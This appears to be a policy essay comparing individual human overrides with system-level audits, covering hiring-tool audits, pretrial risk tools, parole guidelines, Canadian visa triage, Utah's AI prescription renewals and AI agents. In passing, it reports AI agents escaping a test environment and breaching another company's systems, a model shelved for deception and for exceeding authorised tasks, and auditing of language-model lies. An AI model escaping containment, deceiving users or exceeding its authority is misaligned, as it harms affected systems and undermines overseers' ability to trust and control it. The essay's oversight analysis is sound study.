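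The agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It has since gained funding, staff and a research division under a new commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

### What auditors can see, and who pays them

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 also does not specify how an auditor gets access to the software or what evidence to collect. Most employers lease their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see its inner workings or training data.

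How much this matters depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information they received. One task was to estimate the gap between a program's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large network, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the program's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap can be calculated from visible outputs, so auditors mainly need enough of them. By this reasoning, better applicant data would improve New York's audits more than access to the software's code would.

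Access matters more if the company might cheat. In a second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the program's response to a different input. Simulated auditors that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. With full access to the internal calculations, their average AUC rose from 0.50 to about 0.7. In a third task, auditors tried to detect lies by language models. With full access and plenty of data, they reached an AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, so an auditor with full access can still miss a failure that nobody thought to look for.

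Companies often set the terms of access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

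Auditors also face financial pressure, because the organisation being audited pays most outside auditors of algorithms, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). The paper proposes grading an audit separately on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's tools share components with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades applies to the whole audit, because even an honest auditor learns little from a falsified log.

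When organisations use AI systems to audit other AI systems, adding more auditors helps little if shared components make them tend to miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that n similar auditors are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

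### Would better audit law help?

Defenders of audits reply that New York's experience is a reason to write better laws. Gerchick and colleagues, who consider the city's audits inadequate, make ten recommendations for future laws. They propose, for example, that employers send each audit to a public archive, state which version of the software it covered and keep earlier audits available. Some employers now replace the old audit when they post a new one, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has become fairer.

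Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry they audit. They also want payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

These changes address real faults, but a law could go further and make employers register all their hiring software, whether or not they thought it needed an audit, so that a missing audit report would become informative. Legislators may not do this. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants but no bias audits, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It does let courts consider evidence that an employer tested for bias.

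Stricter wording may also achieve little without an agency that is willing and able to enforce it. The Comptroller found that New York's agency could already look for violations without waiting for complaints, but rarely did. No law can make 500 outcomes as informative as 3,900, but a law could let courts that use the same tool pool their records, or authorise a small number of random releases to show how people above the threshold behave.

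## How pretrial risk assessment regimes divide the two

New Jersey has the pooled records that many local audits lack because it uses one pretrial tool statewide and its judiciary checks the scores every year. Kentucky added a recommendation to scores that judges could already see, and outside researchers later determined what the addition changed. California lets counties use different tools but sets a minimum schedule for testing them. Judges in all three states can depart from the recommendation in an individual case.

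| | New Jersey, since 2017 | Kentucky, 2011–2013 | California, since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the objective | Voters and legislators set the legal aims, and a foundation chose what the scores predict | The pretrial services agency | State law sets the aims, and each tool's developer chose what it predicts |
| Who sets the threshold | Court administrators and the state Supreme Court, plus the legislature for some gun charges | The legislature | Local courts and pretrial agencies |
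| Who may override | Judges, though they can order detention only if a prosecutor asks for it | Judges | Judges |
| Who audits | The judiciary itself | Outside researchers | Pretrial agencies, with yearly reports from the Judicial Council |

Little general law governs these arrangements. *Judging Risk*, by the law professors Garrett and Monahan, points out that states have made risk tools advisory and that criminal justice lacks the rules on peer review and judicial review that apply to such assessments in other areas of law.

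### New Jersey's score and its framework

New Jersey's voters helped choose the objective of pretrial decisions. Before 2017, a judge setting conditions of release could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court. In November 2014, more than 60 per cent of voters approved a constitutional amendment that let judges detain people who endanger the public. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Criminal Justice Reform Report to the Governor and the Legislature*, which covers 2017, judges now also consider the danger to the community and the risk that the defendant will obstruct justice.

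The Public Safety Assessment covers most of that objective with two scores, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity, and a flag for a raised risk of a new violent offence. It uses nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. Unlike Kentucky's old checklist, it ignores addresses and drug use. It has no score for obstruction, so a judge who fears that a defendant will threaten a witness has to rely on other evidence.

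The New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) turns the scores and the current charges into a recommendation. Staff work through its steps in order and do not reach the scores until step 9. Before that, they check whether the defendant faces one of a list of serious charges, some of which lead directly to "No Release Recommended". At step 8, two separate earlier arrests with charges still pending also lead to that recommendation, though later steps can still apply.

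For a defendant who scores 3 for new criminal activity, the framework has recommended release with the lightest level of monitoring, based on the scores alone. If the charge is a serious offence covered by the state's No Early Release Act, and no earlier step has dealt with it, the recommendation moves up one level. If the charge is carjacking, the framework recommends detention, even for someone with the lowest possible scores.

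The score already counts a pending charge, so step 8 gives much the same fact extra weight. Federal probation officers made their forecasts worse when they counted a fact twice. But the framework isn't a forecast. The New Jersey Judiciary says it depends mainly on the charges and on "the risk that the criminal justice system is willing to tolerate". A state may reasonably tolerate less risk from someone accused of carjacking than from someone accused of shoplifting, even if the two are equally likely to be arrested again.

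### Who has changed the framework

Under New Jersey law, the administrative director of the courts approves the risk assessment instrument, but several other people have shaped how the state uses it.

The first changes came within months. The framework had originally recommended that judges detain the riskiest defendants or, failing that, impose strict conditions. In March 2017 the administrators changed the wording to say clearly that they did not recommend release. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey vs. C.W.* describes a trial judge who did not have that clarification when releasing a defendant.

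In April, after consulting police and prosecutors, the New Jersey Attorney General (2017) asked the courts to modify both the assessment and the framework. Court administrators also proposed changes to the recommendations that year. When announcing the proposed changes, New Jersey Courts noted that detention was already recommended for murder, sexual assault, first-degree robbery and several other charges.

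A later change to the printed assessment began with individual appeals. The assessment described attempted murder as "Charge(s) include murder", and three appellate decisions between 2019 and 2021 pointed out the confusion. *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2021), a directive to the state's courts, announced new wording that the Supreme Court had approved. The scores and recommendations stayed the same. Reviewing single cases exposed a fault that a table of rearrest rates would not have shown, because it was in the explanation given to the judge.

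The legislature intervened more forcefully in June 2022. A new law required pretrial staff to recommend no release for certain gun charges, and the courts revised the framework to match (New Jersey Courts, 2022). The law also made it harder for defendants to persuade a judge to depart from that recommendation. Defendants in New Jersey normally start with a presumption of release, but New Jersey Courts said that a "no release" recommendation for one of the listed charges may be enough to overcome it if the defence offers no answer.

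The New Jersey Attorney General controls a separate threshold, which applies before a judge decides on release. Police can release an arrested person with a summons, or ask a judicial officer for a warrant that sends them to jail for a day or two while staff prepare the assessment. In a revised directive, the Attorney General told police to presume in favour of a warrant when either score was at least 3, rather than at least 4. The stated reason was consistency with the framework, which recommends monitoring at a score of 3. As a result, someone for whom the framework recommends release with light monitoring may first spend up to 48 hours in jail.

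### What the yearly scores test

Every year the judiciary calculates research scores for everyone charged, including people whom the police released with a summons. It then follows those who were free before trial until their case ends or until 31 October of the following year, whichever comes first. New Jersey Courts reported these results for people arrested from 2021 to 2023:

| Year of arrest | New charge, score of 1 | New charge, score of 6 | New violent charge, no flag | New violent charge, flagged |
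|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11.6% | 58.2% | 8.5% | 17.1% |
| 2022 | 13.0% | 58.7% | 8.5% | 15.8% |
| 2023 | 10.9% | 66.2% | 7.7% | 20.3% |

The score for new criminal activity clearly separates low-risk from high-risk people. The violence flag is much weaker. Flagged defendants were more than twice as likely as others to face a new violent charge in 2023, but about 80 per cent of them faced none.

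This test is better than one limited to defendants who went before a judge because it includes people released with a summons. But selective labels remain a problem, since the 66.2 per cent covers only people who scored 6 and were released. The rate for everyone with that score could be higher or lower.

The data also leave out expunged cases, because the judiciary's systems delete a record as soon as a court expunges the case. Two laws, passed in 2019 and 2021, made expungement much more common. The judiciary says that people whose low-level cases were deleted were generally at lower risk of rearrest. Removing them can therefore raise the published rate of new charges even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose 1,000 people with a score of 1 go free and 100 face a new charge, a rate of 10 per cent. If courts expunge 200 of these cases, and only eight involve someone with a new charge, the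 rate among the rest is 92 out of 800, or 11.5 per cent.

Slower courts cause a similar problem, because people who wait longer for trial have more time in which to be arrested. About 78 per cent of the cases begun in 2017 had ended by the October cut-off, but only 47 per cent of those begun in 2023 had. The share of released defendants newly charged with a serious, indictable crime was just under 14 per cent before the pandemic, just over 20 per cent from 2020 to 2022, and 17.6 per cent in 2023. The judiciary blames the increase partly on longer waits. It could test this by publishing the number of new charges per month of release, which would also make the yearly scores easier to compare.

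The chapter on the scores gives no separate results for Black and white defendants. Such results would be useful because, as another chapter reports, Black people make up 15 per cent of the state's population but received more than half of the warrants that sent people to jail from 2020 to 2023. The figures don't show whether the scores, the charges or police decisions contributed most to this disparity.

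### How often judges depart in New Jersey

The latest report covers rearrests, court appearances, the scores, race and the jail population, but not how often judges depart from recommendations. The report on 2017 comes closer, showing that prosecutors asked courts to detain 19,366 of the 44,319 people charged by warrant and that courts detained 8,043. These figures still don't show how often judges departed from the framework, because a prosecutor can seek detention for someone the framework would release, and a judge who refuses may be agreeing with the framework.

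In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, cited in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, 79 per cent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tools' recommendations. Court records from Kentucky do not match these self-reports.

### One recommendation, added to existing scores

Kentucky's 2011 law added a recommendation of release without money bail but did not change how risk was scored, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk scores. If a recommendation only informs judges about risk, it should change nothing, because judges already had access to the risk level. If it also protects judges from blame, they should become more lenient wherever it applies.

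Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded the cases this would have affected. Among the remaining low- and moderate-risk cases, the share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. It did not rise in high-risk cases, which had no recommendation.

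A second test looked at cases on either side of the threshold of 14 points. A defendant with 13 points had a recommendation of leniency and a defendant with 14 did not, but they also differed in other ways. Judges heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and people with 14 points were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Those two differences had existed before the law as well, so Albright could subtract them:

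gap after the law = recommendation + risk label + past convictions = 12.7 points

gap before the law = risk label + past convictions = 6.5 points

effect of the recommendation = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points

Only 16 per cent of people with 14 points avoided money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 per cent.

This may slightly overstate the effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To correct for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 9.9 points after the law and about 8 points before it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in roughly four cases out of five. With that correction, the recommendation made leniency 30 to 40 per cent more common for people near the threshold of 14. Albright's current summary gives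 the same range, which is lower than the 50 per cent McKay reported from an earlier version.

Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had none of the risk factors. Judges could already see that these people were low risk, so the label added almost no information. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 points, which is hard to explain unless the recommendation changed something other than judges' forecasts. Shared blame is a plausible explanation, but the data don't record judges' reasoning, and some may have become more lenient because the legislature had told them what it wanted.

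### Why Kentucky's jails did not empty

Even after the increase, judges waived money bail in fewer than half of the cases where the law recommended it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge waived it for only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overruling the recommendation for the rest. Some judges waived it for more than 70 per cent of these defendants and others almost never did, so a defendant's chances of avoiding money bail depended heavily on which judge set bail.

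The effect on jail was even smaller. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. One likely reason for the small effect is that many of the people who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and been released anyway. Within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its level before the law. Kentucky replaced its checklist in 2013, so the later part of that decline happened under a different tool.

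In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found that the reform had no effect on racial gaps in pretrial detention once she allowed for differences in regional trends. A statewide threshold can still help one group more than another if judges in some counties ignore it, or if they override it more often for Black defendants, as the 2019 study of Kentucky found.

Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply. They note that voters elect judges in Kentucky, while in New Jersey the governor appoints them, and two governors in a row supported the reform. Angelova and colleagues found that elections affect how judges use these tools.

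The two states also differed in what a judge had to do to keep somebody in jail. A Kentucky judge could set bail higher than the defendant could pay and say a few words to the officer by phone. New Jersey judges ordered money bail for only 44 eligible defendants in 2017. To detain someone, they needed a prosecutor's request and a hearing at which the defendant could present evidence. A harsh override took much more work in New Jersey, which may explain as much of the difference as how the states choose their judges. Comparing two states cannot separate these explanations.

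### California's testing law

California's legislature voted in 2018 to replace money bail with a system built around risk assessment, but voters rejected the plan in a 2020 referendum. Many counties used risk tools anyway. Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, regulates these tools mainly through audits. A pretrial agency that uses a tool must validate it at least every three years and publish the tool's weights. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, must publish yearly reports.

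Published weights help individual defendants as well as auditors. A lawyer who knows that a missed court date adds two points can check whether the agency wrongly counted one.

Kentucky's gain in releases disappeared in about two years, so a validation every three years could miss such a change. Validation could also miss it because it checks how well the scores rank people, and Kentucky's scores might have ranked people well throughout. The yearly reports are more likely to show how judges use the scores, if they compare the recommendations with the decisions.

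The Judicial Council later opposed Assembly Bill 1018, a much broader 2025 bill on automated decisions. Under the bill, people affected by an important automated decision would receive notice and could correct their data and appeal. The Assembly passed it in June 2025, and the Senate postponed its vote to 2026.

The dispute is partly about which kind of oversight is enough. Courts can argue that defendants already have a judge, a lawyer and a right of appeal, and that Senate Bill 36 provides oversight of the tools. This argument is stronger for courts than for landlords or employers, whose applicants usually have none of these protections. But a defendant can appeal the judge's order without ever learning that an error in the score influenced it. A right to see and correct the data would let defendants address such errors without a second review of the whole case.

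### What a judge has to do to override

American agencies control overrides in several ways. Kentucky required a reason, which could be spoken and very short. New Jersey's statute requires judges to explain in the release order why they set release conditions contrary to the recommendation. Federal probation officers need a supervisor's approval to override.

None of these procedures guarantees good overrides. Supervisors approved the federal changes that made risk levels less accurate, perhaps because they shared the officers' fears about the same people. A written reason leaves something to check, but it helps only if it describes the specific case, and judges can easily learn stock wording that fits any case.

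In most of the hearings that sociologist Sino Esthappan observed in a Midwestern court for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the judge opened by declaring that a "statistically validated risk assessment" would guide the day's decisions. When judges departed from a score, they habitually said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case. The word "validated" thus lent authority to decisions that often ignored the tool's ranking.

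Esthappan also interviewed 27 judges in four cities between July 2022 and July 2023. Many doubted the scores but used them when they had little time. One judge described rushing into court, opening a file and going straight to the number. Another found the scores helpful only when they were very high or very low.

Judges' reasons for overriding varied in quality. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. She also detained a man with a low score who was accused of using a gun with an extended magazine. That court's tool had no input for weapon type, so she was using information it lacked. The interview doesn't show whether such weapons predict misconduct on release, or whether she detained him because she found the charge too serious.

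Garcia's two decisions went in opposite directions, but the pressure on judges favours detention. Judges told Esthappan that they feared releasing someone who would then hurt a person, and in one county they spoke of a rule against doing anything that might appear in the next day's newspaper. Overriding a score to detain someone carried no similar political risk. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail, which did not fit the risk assessment, went on to kill. Even if a procedure demanded equal justification for every override, judges would still have more reason to override towards detention.

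The interviews can't show how common each practice is. The 27 judges were 44 per cent of those handling pretrial hearings in the four courts, a high share for research on judges, but court administrators helped with recruitment and all four courts were in large urban counties. The interviews do show that judges who follow a recommendation may not have been persuaded by it. One judge told Esthappan that he sometimes cites the score to justify a release that a victim opposes, which would look like agreement with the tool in the records.

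### Whether audits have changed anything

Large one-off studies have changed what these states do. In 2012, researchers counted the people in New Jersey's jails on a single day and found that 12 per cent, or 1,547 people, were there because they could not post bail of $2,500 or less. The judiciary calls this finding one of the key catalysts for the reform. The one-day count has been repeated every year since 2018, and the share was at most 1.2 per cent in each count from 2020 to 2024. In March 2011, Kentucky adopted the weights set out in a 2010 report by Austin, Ocker and Bhati.

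The routine yearly checks have had less visible effect. New Jersey's stated reasons for changing its framework include unclear wording, court rulings and a new gun law, but not a finding that the scores were inaccurate. This is not necessarily a failure, because a state that finds its tool ranks people well has little reason to change it. Most of the changes were about how much risk to tolerate, which the yearly checks cannot settle.

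A broader review in 2023 did lead to action. The chief justice reconvened a committee of judges, officials, prosecutors, defence lawyers and advocates, with a subcommittee on data. Its 31 recommendations included giving more consideration to detention for repeat offenders and people accused of stealing cars, according to the New Jersey Courts' *Joint Committee Formed by Supreme Court Releases Recommendations for Improving Criminal Justice* (2023). Grant put another into effect in *Criminal Justice Reform* (2023), so police now automatically receive a preliminary assessment when they fingerprint someone and request a warrant. Police representatives had proposed that change, so it is a doubtful example of an audit leading to reform. The framework's rule on two pending arrests did not come from the review either, since it was already in the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation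 Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2022).

Audits seem to have left out overrides almost entirely. Academics measured Kentucky's overrides years after the law took effect, and no change to the state's override rules is known to have followed. New Jersey runs its pretrial process through a single electronic system and produced 54,633 assessments in 2024. The state could add a table to its yearly report showing, for each recommendation, how many people judges released, how many they detained, and how many of those released faced new charges.

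## How parole boards, visa offices, medicine and AI laboratories divide the two

In the 1970s, the United States Board of Parole studied departures from its rules, the kind that New Jersey's reports leave out, and used them to revise those rules. Canada's immigration department, a Utah trial of AI prescription renewals and the leading AI laboratories have divided case-by-case override and system-level audit in other ways.

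| | Who decides or checks single cases | Who controls the system |
|---|---|---|
| Federal parole, 1970s | Examiners, who could depart from guidelines if they gave written reasons | The parole board, which reviewed departures and revised the guidelines |
| Canadian temporary visas | Officers, who make every refusal | The immigration department, with outside review of its model |
| Utah prescription renewals | Physicians, who check every renewal at first and a sample later | The state, which has to approve the first move to lighter checks |
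| Frontier AI | Users and engineers, who approve or interrupt an agent's actions | The developer, which decides whether to release a model |

### Parole guidelines meant to change

In the early 1970s, a federal prisoner's release date depended heavily on a parole board that rarely explained its decisions. The criminologists Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins studied those decisions with the board's help. *Guidelines for Parole and Sentencing* (1978), which they wrote with the board's researcher Peter Hoffman, describes the resulting method. Past decisions had depended mainly on how serious the crime was and how likely the prisoner seemed to reoffend, so the guidelines were a table with those two factors on its sides.

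Each cell gave a range of months. In the mid-1970s, a prisoner with a crime of "moderate" severity and a "good" prognosis would normally serve 16 to 20 months. The prognosis came from a checklist, much like Kentucky's, that covered facts such as earlier convictions and drug dependence. Examiners could pick any date within the range, or go outside it if they gave their reasons in writing.

The board reviewed these departures together. Suppose examiners depart from the guidelines in 150 of 1,000 cases, and in 60 of those they release someone early for doing well in a training programme. The board can decide whether to reward training. If it does, it can write the reward into the guidelines, which also helps prisoners whose examiners never thought of it. If it doesn't, it can tell examiners to stop. The other 90 departures may have nothing in common, and the board can leave such cases to the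 examiners. Kentucky's judges also gave reasons, but nobody had the job of turning them into better rules.

The parole board's guidelines came from its own past decisions, so they could make later decisions more consistent without making them wiser. A board that had been too harsh for years would have produced a harsh table, and its examiners, who shared its outlook, might seldom have departed from it.

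In 1976 Congress wrote the federal parole guidelines into law and required good cause for departing from them. It later abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onwards.

### A visa algorithm that can only approve

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which many tourists and visiting relatives need. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the government's assessment of the system with online discussions among applicants.

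The algorithm sorts applications by complexity and can find straightforward applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse someone. An officer then checks whether the eligible applicants are admissible, and may reconsider their eligibility if something new turns up. The design therefore keeps a person in charge of the decisions that hurt applicants most, which suits the view that individual consideration exists to benefit the person affected.

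Applicants whom the algorithm does not find eligible may still be worse off. Suppose 1,000 people apply and officers working alone would refuse 200 of them. If the algorithm finds 400 of the good applicants eligible, officers assess eligibility for the other 600, and the share they would refuse rises from 20 to 33 per cent. An officer who gets used to refusing one applicant in three may start to read borderline files more sceptically.

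Canadian visa officers do not learn the algorithm's rules or see its analysis of a file. This should reduce automation bias, because they cannot copy a conclusion they never see. But it also makes them less useful for finding faults. They cannot check the algorithm's analysis the way Allegheny County's call screeners could compare a score with what they had heard and read.

The department therefore depends on system-level checks to find faults. Das and colleagues report that these include bias tests, quarterly reviews and a log of overrides. Canada's National Research Council also reviewed the model, a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a sequence of simple questions. The council endorsed retraining the model every three months and suggested trying more complex ones. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

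The council's review treats refusals as a small class in the training data, which suggests that the model learned from officers' past decisions. If so, it can consistently repeat old mistakes, as the parole table can. Retraining could make this worse if the new data includes the algorithm's own approvals, since mistaken approvals would then count as examples of good applicants. The department could guard against this by having officers assess a random sample of applications from scratch. Unlike a lottery for release from jail, this would take only officers' time.

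Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the checks work, because the department has not published many of the records. Only nine of the 65 risk questions on the assessment form call for a long explanation. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

Applicants described larger effects. One was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but the department had already refused them once. Another asked why a friend with C$1,500 for a four-hour layover had been refused for having too little money. These posts show that a human refusal can be as hard to understand as an automated one, but they are not a representative sample and don't show whether the algorithm played any part.

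### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to move from checking every case to checking a sample. Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

Utah normally reserves this work for licensed professionals. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's AI office and licensing division agreed to suspend enforcement of some of these restrictions for 12 months. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. Either the AI office or the company could end it at any time.

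The AI asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines before it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it has to pass complicated cases to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of review. Healthesystems gives the numbers in the original contract:

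| Phase | What physicians check | Original size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to a pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | Every renewal, soon after the AI issues it | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | A random sample of renewals | 5–10% a month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only 10 per cent of cases in phase 2, which conflicts with the state's letter and Healthesystems' summary.

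The state has since made phase 2 harder to reach. Under the revised terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines needs its own 250 renewals, and the office still has to approve the move. Under the old rule, a drug with dangerous side effects could have advanced after 250 renewals that were mostly for safer drugs. The new rule is better, but even if 250 renewals produced no dangerous mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be about one in 80.

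Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wanted the pilot suspended. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a new side effect. It also complained that the state had told it about the agreement only after the system went live.

The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about phase 1, but the board was objecting to renewals without a clinician's judgement, which the later phases are designed to allow. The state did promise to involve the board in reviewing the data, and the two have since set up a working group.

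### What the first results measure

Fierce Healthcare reported the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. They thought 31 per cent of the cases passed to them had not needed a physician. Out of 1,000 requests, that would be roughly:

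| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 655 | 65, mostly for lack of information |
| Pass to a physician | 193 | 87, as overcautious |

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of recommended renewals. This figure overstates agreement with the AI, because the second physicians seem to have reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved. If they had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 9 per cent of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83 per cent of all recommended renewals.

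The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, compares the AI with a more useful benchmark, how often physician reviewers agreed with one another. They agreed with the AI about as often. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and knew what the AI had recommended. The state has begun an independent evaluation. It could also ask some physicians to decide without seeing the recommendation, as Canada's visa officers do.

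The reviewers judged each request on the information that the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of spotting the equivalent of a broken leg, a decisive fact missing from that information. A patient's own doctor might remember a recent hospital stay, but a reviewer who had never met the patient would know about it only if the patient had told the AI. When reviewers objected, they often wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Changing what information the AI must have in every case does more good than overruling it in one.

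Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. People can take over when an AI system reaches its limits, catch its errors, or achieve better results with it than either could alone. Utah's figures suggest that the AI hands over readily and that physicians sometimes object, but they do not show that patients are healthier.

After about three months, the state's update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, because the state had left most measures of benefit to later phases. Doctronic had rated the risk in the reported disagreements as minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities.

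### Fixing the rules instead of the renewal

In May 2026 Utah proposed new rules based on what it had learned. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) first addressed whether the AI should be required to have access to a patient's full health record. The AI had been relying on a record of dispensed drugs, which does not reliably include laboratory results or hospital notes.

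The office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and should record why any patient declined both. A strict requirement would have shut out many people, because about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also pointed out that ordinary renewals often involve little checking. For instance, a Utah pharmacist can sometimes give an emergency refill based only on the pharmacy's own records.

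That comparison is reasonable up to a point, because without an AI renewal a patient may get a hurried human one, or none. But the office conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness. A kidney can deteriorate for months without the patient noticing, and a pharmacist's emergency refill covers only a short gap.

The office was stricter about some drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the FAQ now lists that drug and butalbital as removed. Before renewing certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. These are written exceptions, like those a parole board could have added to its table, and they protect patients whose reviewer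 might not have thought to ask about these risks.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name so that a pharmacist has somebody to call, but in the later phases that physician may not have seen the prescription before it was issued. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber.

Patients can still sue. Doctronic had claimed in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice, and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

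Doctronic can also change the system while it is in use. One of its chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, because physicians had found it overcautious. The state welcomed the caution and was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The health law scholar Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. If Doctronic makes its AI more willing to renew, the 91 per cent agreement rate will no longer describe the system patients use.

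Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase 1, so nobody has yet tested the change from full review to sampling. Utah is expanding the approach anyway. A second company, Legion, must also have physicians review its first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that three more pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

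### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI laboratories face a similar choice about agents, AI models that can carry out tasks on a computer. An agent may ask permission before it runs a command or edits a file, and the user's answer affects only that action. A decision about whether to train or release the model affects all of its later actions.

As users gain experience with an AI agent, they tend to stop approving each step and interrupt it more often instead. In Baum and Laux's terms, they change from a gate to a switch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

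This could be a sensible change, because someone who watches for trouble may catch more than someone who clicks "approve" 200 times a day. But the figures don't show whether the interruptions prevented mistakes, and experienced users may also give the agent different work.

According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The figure doesn't show how often people overrode the AI, because an engineer who contributed may have caught a serious fault, or may have explained the task and accepted the result. To learn whether human involvement improves the code, the company would have to compare the faults that later appeared in similar changes with different amounts of involvement.

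Serious mistakes by agents may also be much rarer than misconduct on bail, which about one in seven defendants in the mid-Atlantic city would have committed if released. If one agent action in 10,000 does serious damage, a user who must approve every action will see 9,999 harmless requests for each harmful one, and few people could stay alert through that. A developer could instead require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database. Utah similarly requires the AI to hand over any patient who reports bleeding.

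### Decisions about whole models

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

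Deception is a good reason to review AI agents at the level of the system. A user who approves an action often relies on the agent's own account of what the action will do, so a misleading account can lead the user to approve something they would otherwise reject. A user who notices the deception may take it for an isolated error. Testers who run the same model many times can see whether it misleads people more often than its predecessor did.

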